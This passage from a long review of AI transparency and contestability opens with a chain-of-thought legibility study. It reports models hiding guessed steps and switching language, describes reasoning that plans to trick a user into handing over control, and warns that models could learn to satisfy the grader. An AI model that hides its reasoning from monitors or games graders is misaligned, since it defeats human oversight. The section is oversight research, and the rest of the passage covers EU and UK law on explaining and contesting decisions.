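| A complete derivation in English, then a change of mind that cites "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

Emmons and colleagues give clear reasoning in German a score of zero, which looks harsh, because they assume that the first person to check the reasoning is the one who asked the question, and they want any unexpected change of language to be flagged. They accept that this rule would not suit a task like translation.

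The last row gets full marks even though its final step is nonsense and contradicts the answer, because neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct or agrees with the answer. This fits the researchers' concern, since a reader can still catch a model that writes that it will trick the user into handing over control of a computer, then adds a paragraph of innocent excuses. Missing or unreadable reasoning is more dangerous to that reader than bad reasoning they can see. A high score from Emmons and colleagues does not mean that a text is legible in Kirchner and colleagues' sense, which is about whether people can tell a right solution from a wrong one.

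Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to hard questions. On an easy question, the model might not need to write its reasoning down, so the text could be unrelated to how it reached the answer. When a model fails, its reasoning is often muddled because the question was too hard, so scoring wrong answers would confuse readability with ability.

The grader is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check it, the researchers took good reasoning and damaged it. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced the legibility score to somewhere between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs reduced coverage but often left legibility high, as it should. They then tested five models that were available in 2025:

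| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

The small differences in legibility between models in the table probably don't mean much, because using a different grader lowered Qwen3's score to 93.6%, a bigger change than any of those differences. The lapses are more interesting. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, or claimed to remember a result from a textbook.

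These scores may not measure what a person would understand. The grader is told to imagine a typical person without aids, but many of the questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems that most people could not follow even with a good explanation. A score of 99% therefore probably means that the reasoning was in orderly English, not that a typical reader could follow it. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that coverage scores also depend on the grader's own abilities, which determine which steps it judges a model can skip, so a very capable grader might miss a gap that would stop a human reader. Researchers could test this by giving people the same texts and seeing whether they can reconstruct the answers.

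Emmons and colleagues present the scores as an early warning about how models reason by default. The scores do not test whether a model would hide its reasoning on purpose, or whether its written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. The researchers advise developers not to train models to score well, because a model might learn to satisfy the grader without making its reasoning easier for people to read.

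## The case for a power to contest

A legible notice could show the applicant that the bank has her income wrong, but she would still need someone at the bank to change the figure. Some political philosophers, lawyers and designers therefore see the standing to challenge a powerful institution's decisions and get them changed as the main protection against it.

### Freedom and goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his version of this view on a definition of freedom. *Freedom and political form* (Axtmann, 2019) explains that, for Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices and she has no control over that power. This is true even if the other person likes her and never interferes. Suppose a bank manager can grant or refuse loans as he pleases and approves an applicant because he is fond of her family. She has her loan, but she depends on his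 goodwill and will need to keep it to get another. Pettit calls this *domination*. Someone who defines freedom as the absence of interference would see no loss of freedom here, since nobody has interfered with her.

Pettit calls power *arbitrary* when it is uncontrolled in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views of what control requires. Frank Lovett thinks power is controlled if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows about them. Pettit thinks the people subject to the power must control it themselves, at least indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob then has power over Andrea, but on terms she set. A bank that reliably applied a published scorecard would largely meet Lovett's standard, but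 it would not meet Pettit's if applicants could do nothing about the results.

Pettit writes mostly about governments, but philosophers in this tradition, called republicans, also worry about private power. An employer can dominate workers who depend on the job to meet their basic needs, and a lender could similarly dominate people who cannot borrow elsewhere.

### The people as editors

In a democracy, elections provide some of this control. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) compares voters to authors, because they choose the people and programmes that produce the laws. But a majority can vote for its own interests at everyone else's expense, and insiders can quietly shape a policy to serve their own interests. People therefore also need to act as editors, which means that any person or group should be able to argue that the reasons their community accepts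 do not support a decision, with some prospect of getting it amended or rejected.

Writers anticipate what an editor will cut, so editors also influence the articles they don't reject. Officials who fear a successful appeal may likewise take more care over decisions that nobody ends up contesting. Editors also issue guidelines to avoid repeatedly fixing the same mistake. Pettit's equivalent is "proactive" contestation, such as constitutional limits that stop a government from doing things people would certainly challenge.

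He sets three preconditions for contesting decisions by argument instead of force:

1. People share a stock of reasons that they all accept as relevant to public decisions, even if they weigh them differently.
2. It is generally clear what the government is doing and how it claims to justify it.
3. People across society trust the bodies that hear challenges to be impartial.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* also requires that opportunities to contest be equally open to everyone.

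A challenger also needs a decision maker whose decisions are reasonably consistent. Pettit illustrates this with three people who vote on three connected propositions. Here is his example recast as a loan committee:

| | Is her income steady? | Should everyone with a steady income get a loan? | Should she get a loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
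| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the committee has accepted two premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Pettit proved that no procedure can avoid this problem if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments and treats all people and issues alike. Pettit wants elected representatives to make most decisions because millions of voters in a series of referendums cannot notice the contradiction and think again, as a committee of three can. A bank that relies on a model nobody can follow may have a similar difficulty. If its staff cannot give the reasons for a refusal, an applicant cannot argue that those reasons do not apply to her.

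Axtmann objects that people are not equally able to contest decisions. Political scientists have repeatedly found that people with less money and education take part less in politics, and that interest groups are less likely to represent them. Pettit would also give many decisions to expert bodies and have complaints heard away from public debate, which Axtmann thinks leaves ordinary citizens with little to do.

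The point about inequality probably applies to bank customers too. An appeals process is most helpful to people who have the time, paperwork and confidence to use it. Pettit's partial answer is that campaign groups can contest decisions on other people's behalf, and he thinks they may matter more in this role than elected politicians.

### Versions for AI

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Pettit's ideas to AI. It calls for clear channels for challenging a decision, an impartial second look, and public reporting on how challenges change outcomes and rules. Reviewers should have guaranteed access to the information they need, including information about the model if the reasons in a particular case depend on it. The second look has to be "more than theatrical", which is hard to ensure when a review body depends on the company it reviews.

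Lawyers and computer scientists have worked out the details in different ways, several of which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. In "The Right to Contest AI" (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban sort possible rights along two axes. A contestation *rule* spells out details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation *standard* says only that people may contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. A right can also be purely *procedural*, or it can be *substantive*, in which case it specifies grounds for a challenge as well. For the loan, the four combinations might look like this:

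| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | She has 30 days to appeal, and the bank has 14 days to reply. | The same deadlines apply, and the bank must reverse any refusal based on a wrong fact. |
| Standard | She may contest the refusal. | She may contest the refusal if it is inaccurate or unfair. |

With only the bottom left version, the bank could design a process that technically lets her contest but almost never changes anything. The top left version guarantees her a prompt reply, though the reply could just repeat that she scored 85.

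Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller examined what a contestation process contains in "Conceptualising Contestability" (2021). Someone first has to settle its scope: what people can contest, who can do it, who is accountable and what kind of review they get. The process itself then has six parts:

1. The system makes a decision.
2. The applicant learns of the decision.
3. She learns that she can contest it.
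4. She gets an explanation.
5. She has a way to start a challenge, such as a form.
6. Starting a challenge triggers a review.

An explanation is only one of the six requirements for a contestable system. A bank could explain its decisions very well and still not have a contestable system if, for example, it forgot to tell applicants that they can appeal.

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer propose what Freiesleben and colleagues describe as a formal framework in which people contest decisions by appealing to norms and justifications. The applicant could appeal to the norm that the bank should lend to anyone whose true circumstances earn 95 points. She would not have to dispute the arithmetic, because the refusal violates that norm even though her points were added correctly. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that purely descriptive explanations lack the normative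 basis needed to challenge a decision.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues take the widest view in "Contestable AI by Design" (2022). They look for opportunities to contest a system at every stage, from the first business case through design, data collection, building and testing to deployment and monitoring. They propose system features, such as built-in safeguards, interactive controls and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system, as well as organisational practices, including quality checks after deployment and oversight by third parties. They also recommend "agonistic" development, an idea from political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe, who think that conflict between people with different values is permanent and can be productive. Developers who follow this approach would invite a system's opponents to argue with them, without expecting everyone to agree in the end.

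### What people get to challenge

These accounts differ over the object of the challenge. The applicant could object to at least four things:

| Object | Her objection | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | "I earn 31,000 euros." | the refusal |
| The model | "These points don't reflect who repays." | the points table |
| The rule | "A cut-off of 95 is too strict." | the bank's lending policy |
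| The deployment | "No bank should refuse people by scorecard." | whether the bank uses one at all |

Huang and Grote confine contestability to individual decisions, but people can contest these when staff misuse a good prediction as well as when the data contain errors. Henin and Le Métayer also start from a decision, but assessing it against a norm can easily lead to an argument about the norm. Lyons and colleagues leave the object of contestation open, to be settled in advance. Pettit's editors mostly challenge laws and policies, which is closest to contesting the rule. The legal scholar Marco Almada would let people contest a developer's assumptions and design choices before the system makes any decisions. Alfrink and colleagues cover all four objects.

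A narrow definition has the advantage that a layperson can use it. The applicant can prove what she earns, but she probably doesn't know whether the points reflect who repays. The drawback, as some of the experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues complained, is that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests. One expert recommended class actions against patterns of decisions, though the interviewees thought this option was underexplored in the EU. Another warned that institutions that did contestation properly would be "submerged by requests".

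*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes using the results of challenges to revise the rules, which would help with both problems. If two hundred appeals all involved old income figures, the bank would have good reason to repair the import and would then receive fewer appeals.

### Recourse, review, override and complaint

Several things that organisations offer resemble contestation but give the applicant less.

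Recourse, in her case the advice to earn more, leaves the refusal in place and helps only with the next application. Huang and Grote call contestability backward-looking because it is meant to change a decision the bank has already made.

The bank could provide human review by having an employee check every refusal before sending it out, without involving the applicants. That employee would repeat the sum, get the same score and approve the letter. The payslips would come up only if the applicant could take part. Almada's definition of contestability centres on the ability to seek human intervention. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* reports Claudio Sarra's view that contestability also requires an exchange of arguments between the decision subject and the people in control.

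The power to override a score belongs to the bank's staff. A loan officer may be able to ignore the score and lend to an applicant anyway, but she cannot make him do so or demand his reasons if he refuses. If he overrides the score because he likes her, she is back in the position Pettit calls domination, even though a human has corrected the machine.

Someone refused by a bank can complain that she is unhappy, but her complaint doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the refusal. Complaints can still matter in large numbers, since Pettit counts public opinion as a form of contestation when officials fear it, but one letter to a bank rarely has that effect.

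### When nobody can follow the system

The strongest claim for contestability is that it can partly replace an understanding of how a system works. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency that people want from AI. "Outward" transparency is honesty about things like why a company built a system, what the system can do and whether a customer is talking to a machine. "Functional" transparency is about the system's inner workings, either in general or in a particular case, so it is closer to interpretability and explainability.

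Walmsley thinks that companies can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest, but that functional transparency is often difficult or impossible with machine learning. It can also be undesirable. Job applicants who know that a program favours certain universities can add "Oxford" to their CVs in invisible white text. People also often use machine learning because they don't know in advance which considerations matter, so insisting on a system they fully understand may remove the reason for using it.

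He then argues that a person does not need to know exactly how a system reached a decision in order to challenge it as wrong or unfair. One of his examples is COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Some defendants could not cross-examine it as they could a human witness, and Walmsley considers this as serious a problem as its opacity. He tentatively suggests three ways to make an opaque system contestable:

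- A person with authority treats the output as one piece of evidence and hears the other side. For example, a judge considers the COMPAS score alongside the defendant's arguments.
- Developers ask users during development whether the system seems accurate and fair.
- The system learns from challenges. Spotify's recommendations improve when listeners reject songs, and a risk model could similarly learn from how often parole boards override it.

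Only the first of these gives a particular person a hearing. Consulting users may produce a better system, but it doesn't help someone whom the finished system treats wrongly. Learning from challenges doesn't either, and a model that gets a penalty for every successful appeal might learn to be harsh only towards people who seldom appeal. Walmsley accepts that a defendant is not like a Spotify listener, because the defendant and the state want different things. He suggests also using outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans when the system predicted they wouldn't. But a bank sees that outcome only if it lends the money, so it would never learn that the people it wrongly refused would have repaid.

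One objection to Walmsley's main argument is that a challenger needs some grounds. "I disagree" gives a reviewer nothing to assess, and someone who doesn't know why she was refused may have nothing better to say. Walmsley himself notes that it is hard to confirm that a single decision was discriminatory, because the decision maker can usually find a plausible excuse. Discrimination across a group is easier to detect, since researchers can compare how a system treats different groups without looking inside it.

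The best reply is that the facts of the case can provide grounds for a challenge. The applicant knows what she earns and can prove it with payslips, without knowing how the bank calculates scores. The payslips would be equally good evidence if the bank used a neural network instead of a scorecard. She would still need to know which facts the bank had recorded, or a reviewer would have to compare her documents with the file. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation operating the system should bear the burden of proving that its decision was fair and followed the relevant norms, which would help her further.

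This reply works less well when the file is accurate and the fault lies in the model. Suppose a network marks people down for changing jobs often, although this has no bearing on whether they repay. An applicant with a correct file could send the bank every document she owns without finding the problem. A reviewer might still correct the decision by assessing the application afresh, but only with some independent way to judge who is likely to repay. A reviewer who relies only on the network's score will repeat its error. Contestability is therefore a good substitute for understanding how the model works when the file is wrong, but a much weaker one when the fault is in the model itself.

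A power to contest also cannot replace every kind of transparency. Pettit's second precondition requires people to know what the government is doing and how it claims to justify its actions. This requirement is compatible with Walmsley's argument, because a bank can state its decision, the facts it relied on and its lending policy even if nobody can understand how its model works.

### From contesting to transparency

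Pettit makes contestation depend on transparency. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, which Alfrink co-wrote in 2025, proposes that transparency also depends on contestation. It calls transparency *meaningful* if an organisation can technically produce it, and if it connects with people's own experience and gives them some possibility of action. A freedom of information request might be meaningful to an experienced campaign group but useless to most individuals.

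The paper argues that contestable AI "enacts or prefigures" transparency of this kind. Organisations can build appeals processes and tools for outside oversight. These let people question a system when something in their own lives seems wrong, and they connect information with control. The paper gives the example of an imagined system that tells someone which two facts make her ineligible, lets her report that one is wrong, and then reassesses her case. That exchange would have solved the applicant's problem in a few minutes.

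Part of this argument is true by definition. If transparency counts as meaningful only when people can act on it, an appeals process will help make it meaningful. The more interesting claim is that contesting a decision brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, as when a bank has to look up and disclose an income figure to answer an appeal. This is plausible, but the paper proposes it without testing it. The paper also describes transparency as a basis for contesting decisions, so in its account each depends on the other.

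A little information could prompt a challenge, and the challenge could produce more information. But that depends on what the reviewers have to disclose. If a bank answers every appeal with "decision upheld", applicants can contest their refusals and still learn nothing about what is in their files.

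## How standards and laws define the terms

Official documents rarely distinguish the five terms and hardly ever mention legibility. A typical document has a single principle called "transparency and explainability", which covers disclosing that a system is in use, describing how it works, giving reasons for its outputs and helping people challenge them.

Officials have good reason to write this way, because the properties often support one another. A bank that keeps proper records for its regulator can use them to answer an applicant, who can then use the answer in her appeal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes three of the properties as distinct but supporting each other in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

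Regulators also need terms that apply to very different systems. The same few articles of the European Union's AI Act cover software for marking exams, scoring borrowers and helping officials examine asylum claims. A rule requiring a particular kind of explanation, such as a list of Shapley values, might have suited a credit model, but it would have made little sense for a chatbot and would have become outdated once someone found a better method.

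*Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), which compared a draft of the Act with research on explainable AI, also supports a deeper defence. Researchers in that field treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a quality of the dealings between a system, its makers, its users and everyone else. Lawyers value it mainly because it helps people hold somebody responsible when things go wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to read a legal transparency requirement as engineering instructions, and that engineers should instead ask which designs help the law achieve its aim and which get in the way.

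This justifies using a broad word, but not leaving its parts undefined, because an organisation can then supply whichever part costs least. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* criticises the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and argues that the resulting legal risk will put off investors. The paper's own use of "transparency" is also inconsistent. One of its definitions requires that lay people can understand how a system works, while another covers every way a system conveys what its results mean.

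### Definitions side by side

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a joint AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. Their 2020 report on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, had already defined some of the same terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* gives the relevant principle and explains the reasons for it. Australia published its AI Ethics Principles in 2019, and the British government set out five principles in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

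| Text | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | "What happened": information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it | "How": an account of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | "Why": what an output means to the user, given the system's purpose | No definition, but organisations should let people appeal outcomes |
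| ISO/IEC vocabulary | Appropriate information about the system is available to relevant people | The system can express the important factors behind a result in a way people understand | No definition | No definition |
| ISO/IEC testing report | How far people can get at the algorithm and data | How well people understand how the system reached a given result | How well people understand how the underlying technology works | No definition |
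| OECD | People know when AI is in use and can understand how it is developed, trained and operated | People affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it | No definition | Part of transparency: information that enables people to challenge an output |
| Australia | People can find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them | Shares a heading with transparency | No definition | A timely process for challenging the use or outcomes of a system |
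| UK white paper | Organisations communicate appropriate information to relevant people | Relevant parties can access, interpret and understand how the system makes decisions | No definition | People can contest a harmful decision or outcome, where appropriate |

ISO and IEC have since covered the first two properties in separate documents. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) classifies the kinds of information people might need about a system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for explaining systems.

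NIST uses "interpretability" to mean grasping what an output means. In machine learning, Lipton and Rudin use the word to mean following a model's internal workings, which is closer to what NIST calls "explainability". NIST's distinction draws on psychological research that David Broniatowski reviewed for the agency in 2021, about the difference between remembering the details of something and remembering its gist.

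Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a huge neural network, but tells each applicant how far she fell short and how often people with her score have failed to repay. The output would be interpretable in NIST's sense, although nobody could follow the network. A short points table printed entirely in internal codes would have Lipton's simulatability, because anyone could trace the sum, but it would not be interpretable in NIST's sense, because the applicant wouldn't know what her result meant. The ISO/IEC testing report uses "interpretable" in something like Lipton's sense. A bank that buys an "interpretable" system should therefore ask the supplier which document's definition it is using.

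NIST explicitly assumes that people perceive a system as risky because they cannot make sense of its output. If so, explaining and interpreting the output should reassure them. But the applicant's problem was a wrong number in her file, and understanding her score better would not have corrected it. NIST does warn that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

### Challenge as a part of transparency

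The OECD lists several purposes for which organisations should provide information, the last of which is to enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. In the explainability part of its rationale, the OECD likewise expects easy-to-understand information about the main factors to let people challenge an outcome.

In both places the drafters assume that someone with the right information can mount a challenge. But the principle requires only the information, not a form, a deadline or a person with the power to change anything. A bank could therefore comply fully without having anyone to read the applicant's appeal.

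The OECD's advice about what to disclose is more useful. The OECD suggests that an organisation might explain why similar-looking circumstances led to different outcomes, which is one of the contrastive questions Miller found people ask. It also warns that explainability can reduce accuracy, because a system may have to use fewer variables so that people can understand it. Rudin would reply that accuracy often doesn't suffer with tables of data like the bank's.

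Australia and the UK list contestability as a separate principle, so an organisation cannot satisfy it just by publishing a description of its system. The Australian principle lets people challenge the use of a system as well as its outcomes, which covers an applicant who thinks no bank should refuse people by scorecard. Its guidance adds that, for a challenge to be effective, people need enough access to the information the algorithm used and the inferences it drew.

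But giving contestability a separate heading doesn't create a body to hear appeals. Both sets of principles are voluntary, and the white paper stated that the government's approach would not create new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, uses "transparency" for several largely unrelated duties. Article 13 covers *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, education and credit. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. If a bank uses such a system to score loan applicants, Article 13 requires that the bank, not the applicant, be able to interpret the score, in something like NIST's sense.

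Providers meet this duty partly by supplying instructions that describe what the system can do and where it fails. The drafters evidently expect a deployer with good instructions to read the output correctly. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must also be able to interpret its output. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* objects that this requirement relies on people being good at overseeing algorithms, which studies have found they often are not.

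In Article 50, transparency is closer to labelling. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. A fake photograph can satisfy that rule with a label that doesn't explain how the model made it. The Act's preamble defines a transparent system more generally as one that allows appropriate traceability and explainability, although the marking rule doesn't require explainability.

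Article 86 gives the applicant a right of her own, for which European consumer groups had campaigned. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from their federation, BEUC, sets out the conditions. A deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

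This is a right to an explanation of a decision, so the bank doesn't have to describe its whole model. According to the preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. However, Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to have anyone look at her case again. She can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she thinks somebody has broken the Act, but the authority supervises AI systems and doesn't decide loan applications. It might get the faulty import fixed without reversing the refusal of her loan.

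BEUC wants official guidelines to connect the two articles, so that a consumer first asks for an explanation and then complains if it suggests a breach. It also thinks the explanation should be full enough for her to notice problems such as the provider's use of biased data or a lack of proper supervision. That would make Article 86 much more powerful, but it would require companies to provide evidence against themselves. The phrase "main elements of the decision" seems a weak basis for that requirement.

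### Access and contest in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, separates the right to information more clearly from the right to challenge a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues explain that the GDPR covers any technology that processes personal data, whereas the AI Act is limited to AI systems but covers every kind of data they use. This difference could matter to the applicant, because the bank's record of her income is certainly personal data, but it is debatable whether a simple points table counts as an AI system.

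Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can get a copy of the data that a bank holds about her. If the bank makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, she can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

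The right to a copy of her data would help her most. The copy would show the incorrect income of 28,000 euros, and Article 16 would let her insist that the bank correct it. The correction wouldn't oblige the bank to reconsider the loan, so she would also need the right to contest the decision.

Lawyers have argued for years about whether these provisions add up to a right to an explanation, since that phrase appears only in a non-binding part of the preamble. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's warning that such a right could be an illusion. An organisation might be able to keep making poor decisions as long as it gave people some explanation, even one they couldn't use to challenge the result. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since ruled on two cases about credit scores.

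### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

This left her with nobody to ask, because the lender could say it hadn't calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused the loan. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* summarises the test. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, says that the ruling closed a glaring loophole.

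The ruling mainly concerns who owes the duties. It means that a developer and a deployer cannot avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them. The judges did not settle what "meaningful information" must contain, but AlgoSoc (2024) expected the Court to take a position when the question came up again in an Austrian case.

### Dun & Bradstreet

In that case, a woman tried to get a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. An automated credit check assessed her as unable to afford it, according to HSF Kramer's *AG opinion Balancing automated decision making, trade secrets and EU GDPR*. When she asked for the logic behind the result, she was told it was a trade secret.

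The Court ruled in her favour in February 2025. It recognised a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision and tied that right to her ability to contest the result. The organisation has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data. It can't just send a mathematical formula, which the Court regarded as too complicated for most people to use.

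The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data about her would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It would work well for the refused applicant if the bank told her that it would have accepted an income of 30,000 euros, because she knows that she earns more. It would work less well if the error were in her credit history, since she may not know what her score for that ought to be. She would probably take the explanation as advice to pay her bills on time. (Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong is a separate question.)

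The OECD assumes that information will enable a person to challenge a decision, whereas the Court requires it to. An explanation that leaves the person unable to contest the decision therefore does not meet the legal requirement. If national courts apply this strictly, a letter containing only "your income was too low" should fail. The Court appears confident that a short, simple account written by the company will usually be enough, which is doubtful.

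If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The company therefore can't refuse just by claiming trade secrecy, but the applicant may have to wait for a decision.

### A procedural sedative

Metikoš, who studies judges' use of AI and litigants' right to have it explained, thinks the ruling could make things worse for people who want to challenge a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a month after the judgment, he called the ruling a pyrrhic victory for contestation. By August he was comparing the right to an explanation to a sedative, because it might calm people without giving them anything they could use.

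Metikoš argues that people have a right to an explanation, but not to an accurate one. The company chooses what the explanation includes, and would rather not help anyone prove that it did something wrong. If its model is a black box, even an honest company may not be able to say reliably why the model produced a result, and different methods of explaining it may give contradictory answers. Nobody outside the company can check the explanation, because the Court excluded technical information.

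Metikoš then considers the reply that explanations are worthwhile anyway because they help people trust the system. Research on procedural justice has found that people value being informed and taking part even when this doesn't affect the outcome. He sees that as a danger, because a kind and sensible letter may do more harm than good if it makes people content with a refusal they still have no real means of resisting. This is also a good answer to the OECD, which lists greater acceptance and trust among the aims of transparency.

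Part of the criticism seems too harsh. The Court required the company to describe the principles it actually applied, which at least gives a judge grounds to reject an invented explanation. The refused applicant also doesn't need the formula, because her bank applied the right formula to the wrong income. But an applicant with an accurate file whose lender's model penalises her for changing jobs would need an expert to examine the model, so for her the missing formula is a serious loss. Metikoš worries that companies will use the trade secrets procedure to delay, which is a plausible prediction given how busy data protection authorities are.

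He hopes for more from Article 86 of the AI Act. Judges could read it as requiring models that people can follow, and as giving outside critics as much access as possible. He admits that this reading would have to differ radically from the Court's interpretation of the GDPR.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Six days earlier, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force. National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those that assess credit, to 2 December 2027.

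According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears not to have moved, and on a literal reading it has applied since August. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until this rule applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. Only a court can settle this, but the bank's argument looks slightly stronger, because it is odd to give people rights against a category of system that doesn't legally exist yet.

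The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the rules started, unless their design changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte say that the cut-off for existing systems has also moved to the new deadline. A private bank that keeps its present model unchanged might therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 even in 2028. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For now, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR and the consumer credit directive, which has entitled borrowers to both an explanation and a review since November 2026.

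A Bulgarian court sought an early interpretation of Article 86. The phone company Yettel had sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer objected to the automatic calculation of his fees and argued that Article 86 covered it, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) reproduces. The court asked, among other things, whether a judge could demand the source code and "black box data", and whether a customer had to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after taking him to court.

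It was never a promising test case, because calculating phone bills isn't one of the uses in Annex III. It is unclear what happened to that first reference, but the same court sent another one about the same two parties in July 2025, which suggests that it still didn't have the answer it needed. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) shows that in December 2025 the judges found the second request manifestly inadmissible and did not interpret Article 86, because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer.

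Another reference from Sofia was still pending in August 2026. It concerns a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness prepared his report with software that he had not written. One of the ten questions is whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if the expert has checked the software's result against his own experience. If the court says yes, verification could take the place of explanation, although a person can confirm that an answer looks right without knowing how a program reached it. EU Law Radar points out that if experts had to account for every calculation, they could hardly use proprietary software in court, since its makers won't disclose enough. If experts don't have to, how much anyone can explain depends on the software licence.

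### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions. EU law bans solely automated decisions, with some exceptions. The British law generally permits such decisions if safeguards are in place, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. An organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

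Letting people contest a decision is therefore a separate duty, and nothing in the wording makes it depend on first giving them a good explanation. The duty to inform is vague, since "information about decisions" might mean a full account of the reasons or only a notice that a computer refused a loan. Under Article 15 of the UK GDPR, however, people can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

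The new law also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. A clerk who approves every refusal without looking at the file presumably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. But British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the ruling came after Brexit, so a British credit agency might still argue that it only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision.

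### What experts on regulation think

Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, including people who had worked on the AI Act or served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Their accounts help explain why the terms are grouped together. The expert group borrowed its ethical principles from medicine but replaced beneficence with explainability. One former member recalled that the group knew full explainability wasn't really possible, but included explainability partly because it was also relevant to contestability.

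Most of the experts interviewed thought that challenging a decision requires understanding it. One said that "contesting presupposes understanding", and another valued explainability only because it makes contesting easier. Much of the law is based on the same assumption. However, the interviews show only what experts believe. They did not test whether people who receive explanations go on to challenge decisions successfully.

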